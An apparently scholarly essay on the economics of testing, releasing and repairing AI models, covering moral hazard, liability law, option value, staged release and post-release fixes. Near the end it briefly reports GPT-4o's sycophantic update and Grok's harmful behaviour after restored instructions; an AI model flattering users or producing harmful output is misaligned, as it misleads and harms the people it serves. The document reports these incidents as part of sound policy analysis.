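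The efficient policy for a hosted model would include continued testing after launch, as it does for the enterprise software that Jiang and colleagues study. A developer that released early and then stopped looking for faults would lose much of the benefit that justified the early release. The comparison is loose, because enterprise software customers are organisations with a contract and a specification, whereas an AI model has a vast range of uses and no agreed definition of a fault.

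Users are probably worse testers of an AI model than of a web browser. A browser crash generates its own report, but a wrong answer in fluent prose may go unnoticed, and someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model has no reason to complain. Reviewing conversations on its own servers could help the developer find more of these faults, but would also give it more material to sort. In August and Niculescu's model, more reporting can justify a later release when users find few faults, sorting reports is expensive, and goodwill costs are low.

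*Patching the Cloud* implies that the developer of a hosted AI model will release it earlier than it would release software that customers run themselves, with more defects, and will leave more of them unfixed. This could be efficient, so an early release with known defects doesn't by itself show moral hazard. The prediction is less reassuring for free users, who can't pay less when the model is faulty. Their losses affect the developer only if they leave, complain in public or hurt its reputation with paying customers.

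*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent model that deals with AI directly. In it, an AI developer chooses when software defenders and attackers each get access to a new AI model that can find security flaws. To stop an attack, a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch, and so has the shorter route if both sides get access on the same day. Early access gives defenders a head start, and it produced the best result for both them and the developer across the range of AI capabilities considered. Mozilla, for example, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 Firefox vulnerabilities before that model's public release.

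The size of the benefit is uncertain, because Landolt and colleagues took their estimates of attackers' and defenders' abilities from a panel of language models. They also assume that the developer counts the defenders' welfare as part of its own payoff. A developer that didn't would only lose by delaying, so it would release to everyone at once.

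## When users or third parties bear the harm

A developer that ignores other people's losses will test for the same length of time whether its faults hurt nobody else or hurt thousands. In the earlier example, where the repair cost fell from 16 to 1, each escaped fault did harm worth 5 (in thousands of dollars). The developer bore all of that harm, so cutting testing from 36.9 weeks to 23 was efficient. Now suppose each escaped fault does harm worth 20. The developer still bears 5 of it, through refunds and lost customers, while users and third parties bear the other 15. The developer chooses the same schedules as before because its own costs haven't changed.

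| | Weeks of testing | Escaped faults | Developer's cost | Harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair cost 16, developer's choice | 36.9 | 2.5 | 334 | 37.5 | 372 |
| Repair cost 16, best for everyone | 42.5 | 1.4 | 341 | 21.4 | 362 |
| Repair cost 1, developer's choice | 23.0 | 10.0 | 265 | 150.0 | 415 |
| Repair cost 1, best for everyone | 36.9 | 2.5 | 297 | 37.5 | 334 |

Cheaper fixes still justify some reduction in testing. The schedule that minimizes total cost drops from 42.5 weeks to 36.9, a cut of 5.6 weeks, but the developer cuts 13.9. Its shortfall from the best schedule therefore grows from 5.6 weeks to 13.9. Total cost rises from 372 to 415 despite much cheaper repairs, because the developer saves 69 while everyone else loses 112.5. If the developer had kept its old schedule, the total would have fallen to 334.

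### Why cheaper repairs widen the gap

The developer pays the whole repair cost but bears only part of the harm. When a repair after release cost 16, catching a fault before release saved the developer 20 (15 in repairs and 5 in harm) and saved everyone, including the developer, 35. Now that a repair costs 1 whether it is made before or after release, catching the fault early avoids only the harm, which is 5 for the developer and 20 for everyone. The developer's share of the benefit has fallen from 57 percent to 25 percent.

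The number of weeks by which the developer falls short is

(1/b)·ln[(r − c1 + h)/(r − c1 + s·h)],

where r is the repair cost after release, h is the full harm per escaped fault and s is the developer's share of it. If r is large, the fraction is close to 1 and the shortfall is small. As r falls towards c1, the fraction approaches 1/s, which is 4 in the example. The number of faults at the start and the weekly cost of testing both cancel out, so a developer with a very buggy product falls short by as many weeks as one with a clean product.

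A shortfall doesn't always mean that cheaper repairs raise the total cost. Let g be what the developer saves by catching a fault before release, and e the harm per fault that it leaves to others. The total cost of the developer's choice is then

c1·a + (c3/b)·[1 + e/g + ln(abg/c3)],

which is lowest when g equals e. Cheaper repairs therefore reduce the total as long as the developer has more at stake in each fault than it leaves to other people, and raise it after that. In the example, the total falls slightly, to 370, as the repair cost drops from 16 to 11, and then climbs. It passes the original 372 when a repair costs about 7.5.

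If other people bore only 5 per fault instead of 15, the same drop in repair cost from 16 to 1 would lower the total from 347 to 315. The developer would still stop testing about seven weeks too early, and a better schedule would lower the total to 300. So moral hazard can lead to too little testing even when the cheaper fix leaves people better off overall.

Faster fixes also shorten the harm, which the example has ignored so far. Suppose delivering fixes over the internet cuts both the repair cost and the harm from each escaped fault, and the developer still bears a quarter of that harm. It will then test even less, because each fault costs it less. The harm per fault has to fall from 20 to about 8.4 before the total returns to 372, and by then the developer tests for only 14 weeks. If the harm falls to 5, the total is 346, lower than before the change even though 40 faults escape. A developer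 that defends a shorter schedule by pointing to fast patches therefore needs to show how much harm the patches prevent.

### When a better safeguard lowers welfare

Hoy and Polborn derived a general condition for this kind of backfire. Their model covers any group whose members' care protects both themselves and others, such as drivers or people exposed to an infectious disease. A better safeguard can leave such a group worse off only if it makes everyone less careful and the loss from other people's carelessness outweighs the safeguard's direct benefit.

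In Hoy and Polborn (2014), in *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities*, each person's payoff f depends on their own care, the average care of everyone else, and the quality of the safeguard, θ. If V(θ) is each person's payoff once everyone has adjusted, then

V′(θ) = f3 − f2·f13/(f11 + f12).

Here f3 is the direct benefit of a slightly better safeguard, and f2 is what a person gains when others take slightly more care. The term f13 is the change in the reward for a person's own care as the safeguard improves. The sum f11 + f12 is the change in that reward as everyone takes more care, and it is negative by assumption. The fraction −f13/(f11 + f12) is therefore the change in everyone's care when the safeguard improves slightly. If an airbag makes caution less worthwhile, f13 is negative, so care falls, and the fall reduces welfare in proportion to f2.

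The formula has no separate term for a person's own drop in care. They had already chosen the level of care that suited them best, so a small change from it barely affects them. The loss comes from everyone else reducing their care too.

Hoy and Polborn illustrate this with a disease whose treatment improves, so that falling ill takes away 9 healthy years of life instead of 10. In one case, a person's own precautions account for 30 percent of their protection and other people's for the rest. Everyone becomes a tenth less careful, and the chance of illness rises from 10 to 13 percent. Each person's total loss, including the burden of taking precautions, rises from 1.45 to 1.535 healthy years. In another case, only a person's own precautions matter. The chance of illness rises more, from 20 to 30 percent, yet the total loss falls from 7 to 6.75 healthy years, a bigger improvement than if nobody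 had changed their behaviour. So a rise in accidents or escaped faults is a poor guide to whether people are worse off.

The players in this model are all alike, and each one both creates risk and suffers from it. When the safeguard backfires, everyone loses, so everyone has a reason to support a rule requiring more care. This doesn't hold for a developer and the public. In the worked example, the developer gains from the change that hurts other people, so it has no reason to support a rule that would stop it.

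If regulators can't observe how careful people are, Hoy and Polborn recommend taxing devices that limit only the owner's loss. Taxing quick repairs would be a mistake, because they also protect outsiders. They add that the tax on devices would be unnecessary if everyone took proper care. A developer would do so only if someone charged it for the harm its faults cause.

### Users who know the risk

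Market pressure can make firms account for harm to their customers. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates this with restaurants and food poisoning. If diners know how risky each restaurant is, they compare prices after adding the expected cost of getting ill. A restaurant that spends less on hygiene can charge less for a meal, but it loses customers who expect illness to cost them more than they save.

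The same reasoning applies to the software example if the uncharged harm of 15 per fault falls entirely on customers who know how long the developer tested. Extending testing from 23 weeks to 36.9 would cost the developer another 32 and spare its customers 112.5 in harm. Customers would pay enough extra to cover the longer testing, so the developer would choose it without legal pressure.

In Shavell's analysis, diners may know that restaurants in general are risky but be unable to tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. A restaurant that improves its hygiene then can't charge more for its meals, so no restaurant has a reason to improve. Diners may eat out less often, but the kitchens stay dirty. Shavell concludes that in this situation a court should not accept a seller's defense that customers accepted the risk.

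Most users of AI models probably know that models make mistakes, but they can't easily tell whether a particular model went through 23 weeks of testing or 37. Published test results help a little, though developers can choose which to publish.

Third parties can't pressure the developer through the price, however much they know. A patient whose doctor relies on a faulty model, or a company attacked by a criminal using a model, may never have bought anything from the developer. Shavell gives the similar example of a pedestrian hit by a taxi. The pedestrian has no say in the fare, and if it doesn't include the cost of the injuries that taxis cause, passengers take too many rides.

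### Strict liability and negligence

Courts can instead hold the developer to *strict liability*, under which whoever causes a harm pays for it, no matter how careful they were. *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell, 2002) explains that this makes the injurer's costs equal to everyone's costs, so the injurer's cheapest choice is also the best one overall. In the worked example, the developer would pay the other 15 per fault, and would then test for 36.9 weeks at a total cost of 334.

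Liability can help a lot even when it covers only part of the harm. If the developer were charged for half of the harm it currently doesn't pay for, it would test for 32 weeks, and the total would be 341. The first weeks of additional testing bring the biggest gains because testers find the most faults then.

Developers never pay for some of the harm their products cause, because a victim has to notice the damage, trace it to the product and decide a claim is worth the trouble. Small losses spread over thousands of people may never lead to a lawsuit.

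Under the *negligence* rule, an injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the law requires 36.9 weeks of testing. A developer that complies spends 297, while one that stops after 23 weeks has to pay for all the harm, which brings its costs to 415, so the developer complies. The 2.5 faults that still escape do 37.5 of harm to others, which the developer doesn't pay for. If the product is worth 310 in all, the developer will release it, although the total cost to everyone is 334. The price will also be too low and sales too high, as with the taxi rides.

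A court also has to find out how much care the developer took. Shavell (2018) points out that drivers may go on texting under a negligence rule because they expect nobody will be able to prove it. Strict liability gives them a reason to stop even if nobody can prove they were texting. A court can check whether a developer ran a standard set of tests, but would find it much harder to judge whether the testers looked in the right places. It would also have to update the required testing schedule as repair costs changed. If it accepted the industry's usual amount of testing as the standard, all developers could cut testing together and still meet it, however harmful the cut was.

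### Developers that can't pay

Strict liability works only if the developer has enough money to pay for the harm it causes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes an injurer with assets of $30,000 that treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because it can't lose more than it has. A larger example is an electric utility worth $100 million that is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and then spend too little on safety.

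The same problem arises in a modified version of the worked example. Suppose that a repair costs $1,000 and only one of the 100 faults does any harm, but that harm is $2 million, which keeps the average at $20,000 per fault. The developer is strictly liable for all of it but has only $500,000 left to pay claims. The fault can therefore cost the developer at most $500,000, an average of $5,000 per fault. It tests for 23 weeks, the same as a developer that is legally liable for only $5,000 of the $20,000 average harm.

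Negligence works better than strict liability here, as Shavell showed, because an injurer that takes proper care isn't liable. If the legal standard is 36.9 weeks of testing, complying costs this developer 284, while testing for 23 weeks and risking bankruptcy costs 265, so it still chooses to be negligent. But a developer with about $740,000 or more would comply. Under strict liability, that developer would test for only 27 weeks, and would choose 36.9 only if it had the full $2 million.

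Insurance could in principle solve the problem, since an insurer can pay claims that the developer can't, but a poor developer has little reason to buy it. The developer with $500,000 would spend three quarters of the premium for $2 million of cover on harm it would never have to pay for itself. A risk-neutral developer, which cares only about average cost, won't buy any insurance unless the law requires it.

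*Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it when they can't. An insurer that can observe a developer's testing will charge more if the testing period is short. If it can't, it will charge every developer the same premium, so most of the benefit of extra testing will go to the insurer. *The Welfare Economics of Moral Hazard* (Arnott and Stiglitz, 1990) explains that this is why insurers usually leave part of the loss with the customer, since complete cover removes the financial reason to avoid accidents. An insurer could probably check how long a developer tested a model, but would struggle to judge how good the tests were.

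Shavell also examined rules that keep firms without enough assets out of risky activities. These rules may shut out small firms that would have done more good than harm.

The largest AI companies can pay for most ordinary claims, so for them the problem would arise only with very large harms. A small developer reaches the limit of what it can pay much sooner, but it can still release a model that thousands of people use.

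### Reputation

A company that hurts people may lose customers, which gives it a reason to be careful even without lawsuits. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that this market pressure and safety regulation together make product liability unnecessary for many widely sold products. In the American liability system, legal expenses average more than a dollar for each dollar that reaches a victim. They think liability may be worth its cost where market pressure and regulation are weak.

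Harm to third parties from AI fits this exception fairly well. A developer's reputation suffers only if people learn which model caused the harm and the developer's customers care about what happened to strangers. Customers may care a great deal if a model gives them wrong answers, but much less if it answers them well and also helps a criminal attack someone else.

### The European Union's new rules

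European law will soon make developers liable for more of the harm their products cause. Under the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect in the product caused the damage. Software counts as a product even if the maker runs it on its own servers, and a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer. Anyone who suffers damage can claim, including third parties who never bought or used the product. Manufacturers can't limit their liability in their terms of service, and member states can't cap it.

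The rules apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December. Products released earlier stay under the 1985 directive, but a substantial update counts as a new release, so an older AI model may come under the new rules when its developer makes a major change to it.

Under the directive, a manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose after it sold the product. It loses this defence if it still controls the product, which includes being able to send updates, and the defect comes from its software or from a missing update that safety required. The directive doesn't oblige anybody to supply updates, but a company that could have sent one and didn't may have to pay for the resulting harm. It isn't liable on this ground if it supplied the update and the owner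 failed to install it. The developer of a hosted model can't use this exception, because its users don't install updates themselves.

Releasing a better version doesn't in itself prove that the old one was defective, so a developer can patch quickly without admitting liability. But patching doesn't cancel claims for harm that has already happened, so a developer that plans to release early and repair later has to count that harm in deciding how early to release.

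The directive still covers only individuals, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property that they use only for work, and any data that they use for work, even if they also use the data privately. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination, although other laws may. A company whose files an AI agent deleted would have to rely on its contract or on national law.

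Information isn't a product under the directive either, so the earlier web page with the misplaced decimal point would probably fall outside it. An AI model that gives the same wrong dose is software, and courts will have to decide whether its answer is a defect in the software or just information. They will also have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from a product that everybody knows makes mistakes, given that a warning isn't enough to make an unsafe product legally safe.

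Proving a defect in an AI model could be very hard for an ordinary claimant. If the complexity of a case makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume one unless the company rebuts it. The same applies to the link between the defect and the damage. Manufacturers can still defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states can remove this defence for certain kinds of product. If the manufacturer still controls the product after release, scientific knowledge gained during that time counts too. This gives the developer of a hosted model a reason to keep looking for faults after launch.

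The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This could cover some open-weight models, though a company that builds one into a commercial product would be liable for the defects. The directive also doesn't solve Shavell's problem of the developer that can't pay. It allows but doesn't require member states to set up funds to compensate victims of insolvent companies.

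### The position in the United States

American liability for AI rests largely on state law, and negligence is the usual rule. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, writes that courts generally impose strict liability only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, with blasting as the standard example. He agrees that the activity should have to be dangerous but not that it should have to be uncommon, because he thinks strict liability controls risk better than negligence however common the activity is. General-purpose AI models are so widely used that a court applying the courts' current test would have difficulty calling them uncommon, so a stranger harmed by a model would usually have to show that the developer was negligent.

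American product liability is nominally strict, but many courts judge a product's design by weighing its risk against the cost of making it safer. This test is close to negligence, and courts have the same difficulty judging precautions from outside. Each state's courts also decide for themselves whether a hosted model counts as a product. A developer's terms of service may limit its users' claims, to an extent that varies by state, but they don't bind third parties who never agreed to them.

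Developers often sell the same model in Europe and America, so pre-release testing prompted by European liability could protect American users too. In the worked example with cheap fixes, suppose Europeans suffer a fifth of the uncharged harm and the directive charges the developer for all of that fifth. The developer would then bear 8 per fault instead of 5 and test for 28 weeks instead of 23, which would reduce the total cost from 415 to 364. But the developer could also avoid the extra liability by not selling the model in Europe, in which case American users would get no added protection.

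## When the harm or the release cannot be undone

A developer that pays for every injury its product causes still has to decide how much testing fast fixes can replace. That depends on how much of the harm a fix can prevent.

### What a fix can reduce

The cost of an escaped fault, c2 in the formulas above, has three parts:

c2 = r + k·D + R

Here r is the repair cost, k is the harm the fault does each week while people are exposed to it, D is the number of weeks the developer takes to detect and repair the fault, and R is the lasting harm that remains after the fix. A cheaper repair lowers only r and a faster one lowers only k·D, so neither changes R.

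D runs from when the first user meets the fault, so it includes the time before the developer hears about it. If a fault goes unnoticed for three months, patching it in an hour instead of a week makes little difference. The product k·D also works only if harm builds up steadily. A fault that does most of its damage on the first day is better treated as lasting harm, because no realistic repair will arrive in time.

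In the worked example with cheap fixes, each escaped fault did harm worth 5 (in thousands of dollars), and the best schedule was 23 weeks. Suppose the developer then learns to detect and repair faults almost instantly. If 4 of the 5 was harm done before the fix and 1 was lasting harm, the best schedule drops to about 7 weeks. If 1 was harm before the fix and 4 was lasting harm, it drops only to about 21. As long as a fix costs no less after release than before it, the best testing time can't fall below

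(1/b)·ln(abR/c3),

however good the repairs become. A developer that cuts its testing because it can patch within the hour therefore needs an estimate of R.

### Lasting harm and permanent release

Whether a developer can withdraw a product is separate from whether its harm can be undone. The publisher of a dosage table on the web can take the page down in a minute, but a patient may already have died. A novelist can't correct a typo in copies that readers own, but the typo hurts nobody. A printed dosage table with a misplaced decimal point has both problems. Its publisher can issue a corrected edition, but D lasts as long as anyone keeps using the old one. Similarly, the developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

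A release can also become permanent because people come to depend on the product. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The developer of a hosted model could switch it off quickly, but pupils and teachers who had reorganised their work around it would probably turn to another one.

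### Option value

Economists first studied permanent decisions of this kind in debates about wild land. A valley preserved this year can still be developed next year, but a developed valley can't be restored. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a separate paper by Claude Henry the same year showed that this asymmetry gives waiting an extra value, called *option value* or *quasi-option value*, if the owner will learn something in the meantime.

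Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple derivation. Let W₀ be next period's benefit if the valley is still wild and W₁ the benefit if it is developed, both uncertain today. Then

option value = E[max(W₀, W₁)] − max(E[W₀], E[W₁]),

where E means the average over possible futures. E[max(W₀, W₁)] is what the owner gets on average by choosing after the facts come in, and max(E[W₀], E[W₁]) is what the owner gets by choosing today on the averages. Choosing with the facts is never worse on average, so option value is never negative. It doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

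The same calculation applies to a release that can't be undone. Suppose a product brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 20 percent chance that it is harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 per period. Benefits and damage in the second period count for 0.9 as much as in the first. Releasing now is worth 0.2 per period on average, or 0.38 in total after discounting. Waiting one period and then releasing without learning anything more is worth only 0.18, so releasing now is better. But if the developer will find out during the wait whether the product is harmful, it can release the product only if it is safe. Waiting is then worth 0.72, which makes it better than releasing now. The option value is the difference between 0.72 and 0.18.

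People often leave out the value of learning more before an irreversible decision. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have replaced uncertain future benefits with their averages. Okumoto and Goel's formula leaves this value out too, because it values a week of testing only by the faults that testers catch and assumes that the developer will eventually release the product. Testing can also show that a product shouldn't be released at all, and this information is worth more when the release is permanent.

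Irreversibility alone is still no reason to hold a product back. If the chance of harm in the example were 5 percent, releasing now would be worth 1.52 and waiting only 0.86, even though waiting would show whether the product is harmful. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explains that option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn, all at once.

### When only use reveals the harm

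If the facts can be learned only through use, waiting provides no new information. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) gives the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill to find out whether there is enough to sell. When development is the only source of information, the case for some development becomes stronger, even if it is irreversible. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) later showed that some standard results about option value also change when partial development is possible.

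Gans (2024) applied this to AI in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, society releases an AI system to a share x of its possible users in the first period. The system is harmful with probability p. If it is, the chance that anyone discovers this by the end of the period is also x, rising from zero with no release to one with full release. In the second period society can expand the release, or withdraw it if withdrawal is possible.

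Let B be the benefit per period, H the damage if the system is harmful, and δ the weight on the second period. If the release is reversible, and a quiet first period would persuade society to release to everyone, the expected value of the plan is

(x + δ)(B − pH) + δp(H − B)·x.

If the release is permanent, the value is

(x + δ)(B − pH) + δp(H − B)·x(1 − x).

In both cases, society would get (x + δ)(B − pH) by releasing to the share x now and to everyone later without learning anything. The rest is the value of learning. Discovering the harm in time, which has chance x, saves H − B per user in the second period. The discovery protects everyone if society can withdraw the system, but only the share 1 − x who don't have it yet if society can't.

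This is why partial release can be best. If everyone has a permanent release, society is sure to discover the harm but can't spare anyone from it, while if nobody has it, everyone could still be spared but the harm is never discovered. The product x(1 − x) is zero in both cases and highest when half the users have the system. A positive average benefit, B − pH, raises the best share above half, and a negative one lowers it below half.

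The table uses the same numbers as before, with a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9 on the second period. The last column assumes that waiting one period reveals the harm for certain, instead of using Gans's assumption about learning.

| Chance of harm | Reversible, learning from use | Permanent, learning from use | Permanent, learning by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | release to all | release to all | release to all |
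| 20% | release to all | release to 69% | wait, then decide |
| 25% | release to all | release to 50% | wait, then decide |
| 35% | release to all | never release | wait, then decide |
| 45% | never release | never release | wait, then decide |

At a 35 percent chance of harm, a reversible release to everyone loses 0.4 on average in the first period. But the 65 percent chance that the system is safe makes the second period worth 0.585 today, so the plan gains about 0.19 overall. Releasing to half the users would lose about 0.09, because the chance of harm would still be 21 percent if no harm appeared in the first period. If the release is permanent, releasing to any share of users loses on average, and society should not release the system.

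The recommendations in the January 2024 draft don't follow from its own objective. Under the draft's formulas, a reversible release to everyone is best up to a 61 percent chance of harm, and a permanent release to at least some users is best up to 33 percent. When the chance is 20 percent, the formulas give a permanent release to 94 percent of users. Maximising the objective lowers these figures to 39, 29 and 69 percent respectively. At a 50 percent chance of harm, a reversible release to everyone loses 0.55 on average, although the printed formula gives it as the best choice. The correction doesn't change the direction of the argument. In the version published in 2025, Gans again concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, and more so when adoption is potentially reversible.

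Severe harm can make a release unacceptable even if the system can be withdrawn, because people suffer the first period's damage before anyone can act on it. If the damage were 100 instead of 4, a reversible release to everyone would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm was below about 1.9 percent.

### When time itself reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman reach a more cautious answer because, in their model, society learns as time passes, whether or not anybody uses the technology. Each of the economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and if this disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one a little less likely.

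In the version used for their numerical example, a sector should switch when

Qₙ − Qₒ > pλη·[Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (m − 1)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

Qₙ and Qₒ are the outputs of the new and old technologies, and gₙ and gₒ are their growth rates. The left side is the extra output the sector gains now. On the right, p is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector gets stuck. The bracket is the loss to a stuck sector, which is all the old technology's future output plus the amount by which the damage, at m times the new technology's output, exceeds that output. Future amounts are discounted at the rate ρ.

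Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years before it happens, and a 50 percent chance that a sector gets stuck with the new technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of one falls to about 8 percent. Sectors with low potential damage switch early, and the riskiest switch last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and the old one at 2 percent. If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

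A better technology should spread more slowly because the damage it can do grows with its abilities. With a discount rate of 4 percent, raising growth from 2.6 to 3.8 percent multiplies the present value of a permanent stream of damage by seven. The benefits grow as well, but a short delay hardly reduces them. If the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

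These decades are an illustration, not a forecast, because Acemoglu and Lensman chose several of the values themselves and describe the uncertainty about them as huge. In the model, firms that bear only part of the damage switch to the new technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong order. For example, a platform may be among the first to adopt AI because it profits from AI-generated disinformation, even though that disinformation does great damage to democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest keeping the new technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

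### Whether anyone can find the faults without release

The two models differ mainly in where knowledge comes from. Gans calls learning that needs no release "lab learning" and shows that it gives no reason to hurry. He doubts that it can reveal the harms people worry about most, such as misinformation or the effect on schools, because these depend on how large numbers of people respond. Lab tests may show that AI makes homework easier to fake, but not whether pupils will lose motivation or gain a good private tutor.

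Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can often recognise misuses gradually without widespread adoption. Fisher and Hanemann took a similar view of land. They thought that a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without anyone cutting the forest down, and that this kind of learning is often the more relevant case. They regarded it as an empirical question whether development is the only way to get the information, and how much development it takes.

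For AI models, the answer probably differs from one fault to another. Testers can ask an unreleased model for instructions to make a weapon, or set it to attack a practice network, though they may miss tricks that users discover later. They can't test before release how a society changes when most of its students use the model. Gans's argument concerns effects on society, so using it to justify skipping tests for misuse would be a mistake.

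### Staged release

The second part of Fisher and Hanemann's question, how much development it takes, matters as much as the first. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to the number of users. But if a small group would reveal nearly as much as a large one, a staged release does better than either of his extremes. Suppose releasing the system to 5 percent of users would certainly reveal any harm. At a 35 percent chance of harm, this trial is worth about 0.57 if the release is reversible and 0.52 if it is permanent, compared with 0.19 and zero for the best plans in the table. Gans recommends more small-scale experiments in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024).

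Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, developed this into a theory of how large the trial should be. A developer can first release its system to n of N possible users. The chance of learning how harmful it is equals (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that makes learning certain and α is less than 1, so the first users teach the most. The developer then releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. If the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm from the start, no trial is needed. Otherwise the best trial size is

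n = κ·(αΛN/κ)^(1/(1−α)),

up to a maximum of κ. Λ is the expected gain from knowing the answer later, divided by the expected loss from giving the system to one more person now.

A developer left to itself will run too large a trial. Its Λ is too high because it counts only its own share of the harm and, in this model, is more optimistic than the public. If α is one half, doubling Λ makes the trial four times as large. A larger trial isn't more cautious, because each additional user is someone the system can harm or use to harm others.

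Guerreiro and colleagues treat permanent release as a special case in which a trial cannot inform any later decision, so society should release the system only if it expects more benefit than harm. This rule is too strict when the release can still be limited to the people who already have the system. In Gans's model, a permanent release to part of the population can be worthwhile at a 27 percent chance of harm, even though release is then expected to do more harm than good, because the system can still be withheld from everyone else if it proves harmful.

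Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos that Anthropic announced in April 2026, as an example of a staged release. Besides providing information about the risks, the release gave defenders such as Mozilla a head start on attackers. But a trial among selected companies reveals little about misuse, since they are unlikely to include the people who would misuse the model. A small trial may also miss a harm that occurs once in a million sessions.

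### Speed limits for technology

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning from use with learning by waiting. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. Some facts emerge only when the technology reaches a certain scale, others emerge only with time, and some may need both. For example, a short trial with many users would miss a side effect of large-scale use that takes years to appear, and so would a long trial with few users.

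The regulator in this model doesn't know how or what the firm learns, or exactly how the firm's interests differ from society's. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result from an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the firm may scale up in each period that the regulator raises as it learns. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), recommended a similar cap that moves with the regulator's beliefs, like the boundary of an official trial scheme.

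The proof assumes that the firm is more eager than society to scale up, perhaps because it collects more than its share of the gains or bears less than its share of the losses. If even this firm goes slower than the limit, it has probably learned something worrying or wants to keep the option of stopping, and society benefits from its caution too. The regulator therefore has no reason to tax or push a firm that stays below the limit. A speed limit is also the only robust policy in the model that the regulator would still want to follow after the firm has made its choices. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change may scale up early or hold back to influence them.

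Slower scaling can also allow time to develop defences, a benefit Koh and Sanguanmoo include in an extension. They leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. An AI developer's scale is also harder to define than a car's speed, because new tools or better instructions can make a model more dangerous even if its number of users stays the same.

### Error or moral hazard

When harm is lasting, a developer may test too little by mistake or because of moral hazard, and the testing schedule alone doesn't show which. In the earlier case, each escaped fault did harm worth 20 and a repair cost 1. If all of that harm is lasting, the developer tests for 23 weeks instead of the optimal 36.9, which adds 81 to the total cost.

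If the developer bears all of the harm, choosing the shorter schedule is an error. It may have assumed that patches would prevent most of the damage, or ignored the option value of waiting. It pays the extra 81 itself, so it would choose the longer schedule if it had the right figures. If the developer bears only 5 of the 20, choosing the same 23 weeks is moral hazard, and it would keep the shorter schedule even if it knew exactly how much harm its faults would do. The same is true if it is legally liable for all of the harm but can pay for only a quarter of it.

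The two problems often occur together, because a developer that doesn't pay for a harm has little reason to correct its estimate of it. But they need different remedies. Guerreiro and colleagues found that making a developer pay for all the harm it causes leads to the best decisions if the developer and society agree about the risk. An optimistic developer will still release too widely, because it expects to pay little. The charge is also insufficient when the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. They propose instead that a regulator limit the size of the trial and then approve or refuse the full release. This works even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes, but only if the regulator's estimate of the risk is better than the developer's.

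## Finding and fixing faults in hosted AI models after release

The developer of a hosted model can make D, the time between a fault reaching users and its repair, very short. The available repairs differ in speed and side effects, and none can start until somebody notices the fault.

### The repairs available

Editing the *system prompt*, the model's standing instructions, is usually the quickest fix because the developer doesn't have to change the model's parameters. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI explained in Fortune (2025) that this can change behaviour quickly without a full update. But the prompt applies to every conversation, so an edit can make unrelated responses worse. In April 2026 Anthropic used the system prompt to tell its coding agent, Claude Code, to keep final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code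 quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers later ran broader tests, removing one line of the prompt at a time, and found that the instruction lowered scores on one test by 3 percent. Anthropic withdrew it after four days.

Discarded instructions can also come back by accident, as they did in July 2025 when a software update at Elon Musk's company xAI restored them to its chatbot Grok. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update ran for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot on X.

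A rollback needs an older version that still works and doesn't share the fault. OpenAI took about 24 hours to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company did this gradually to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. A rollback also removes any improvements in the newer version.

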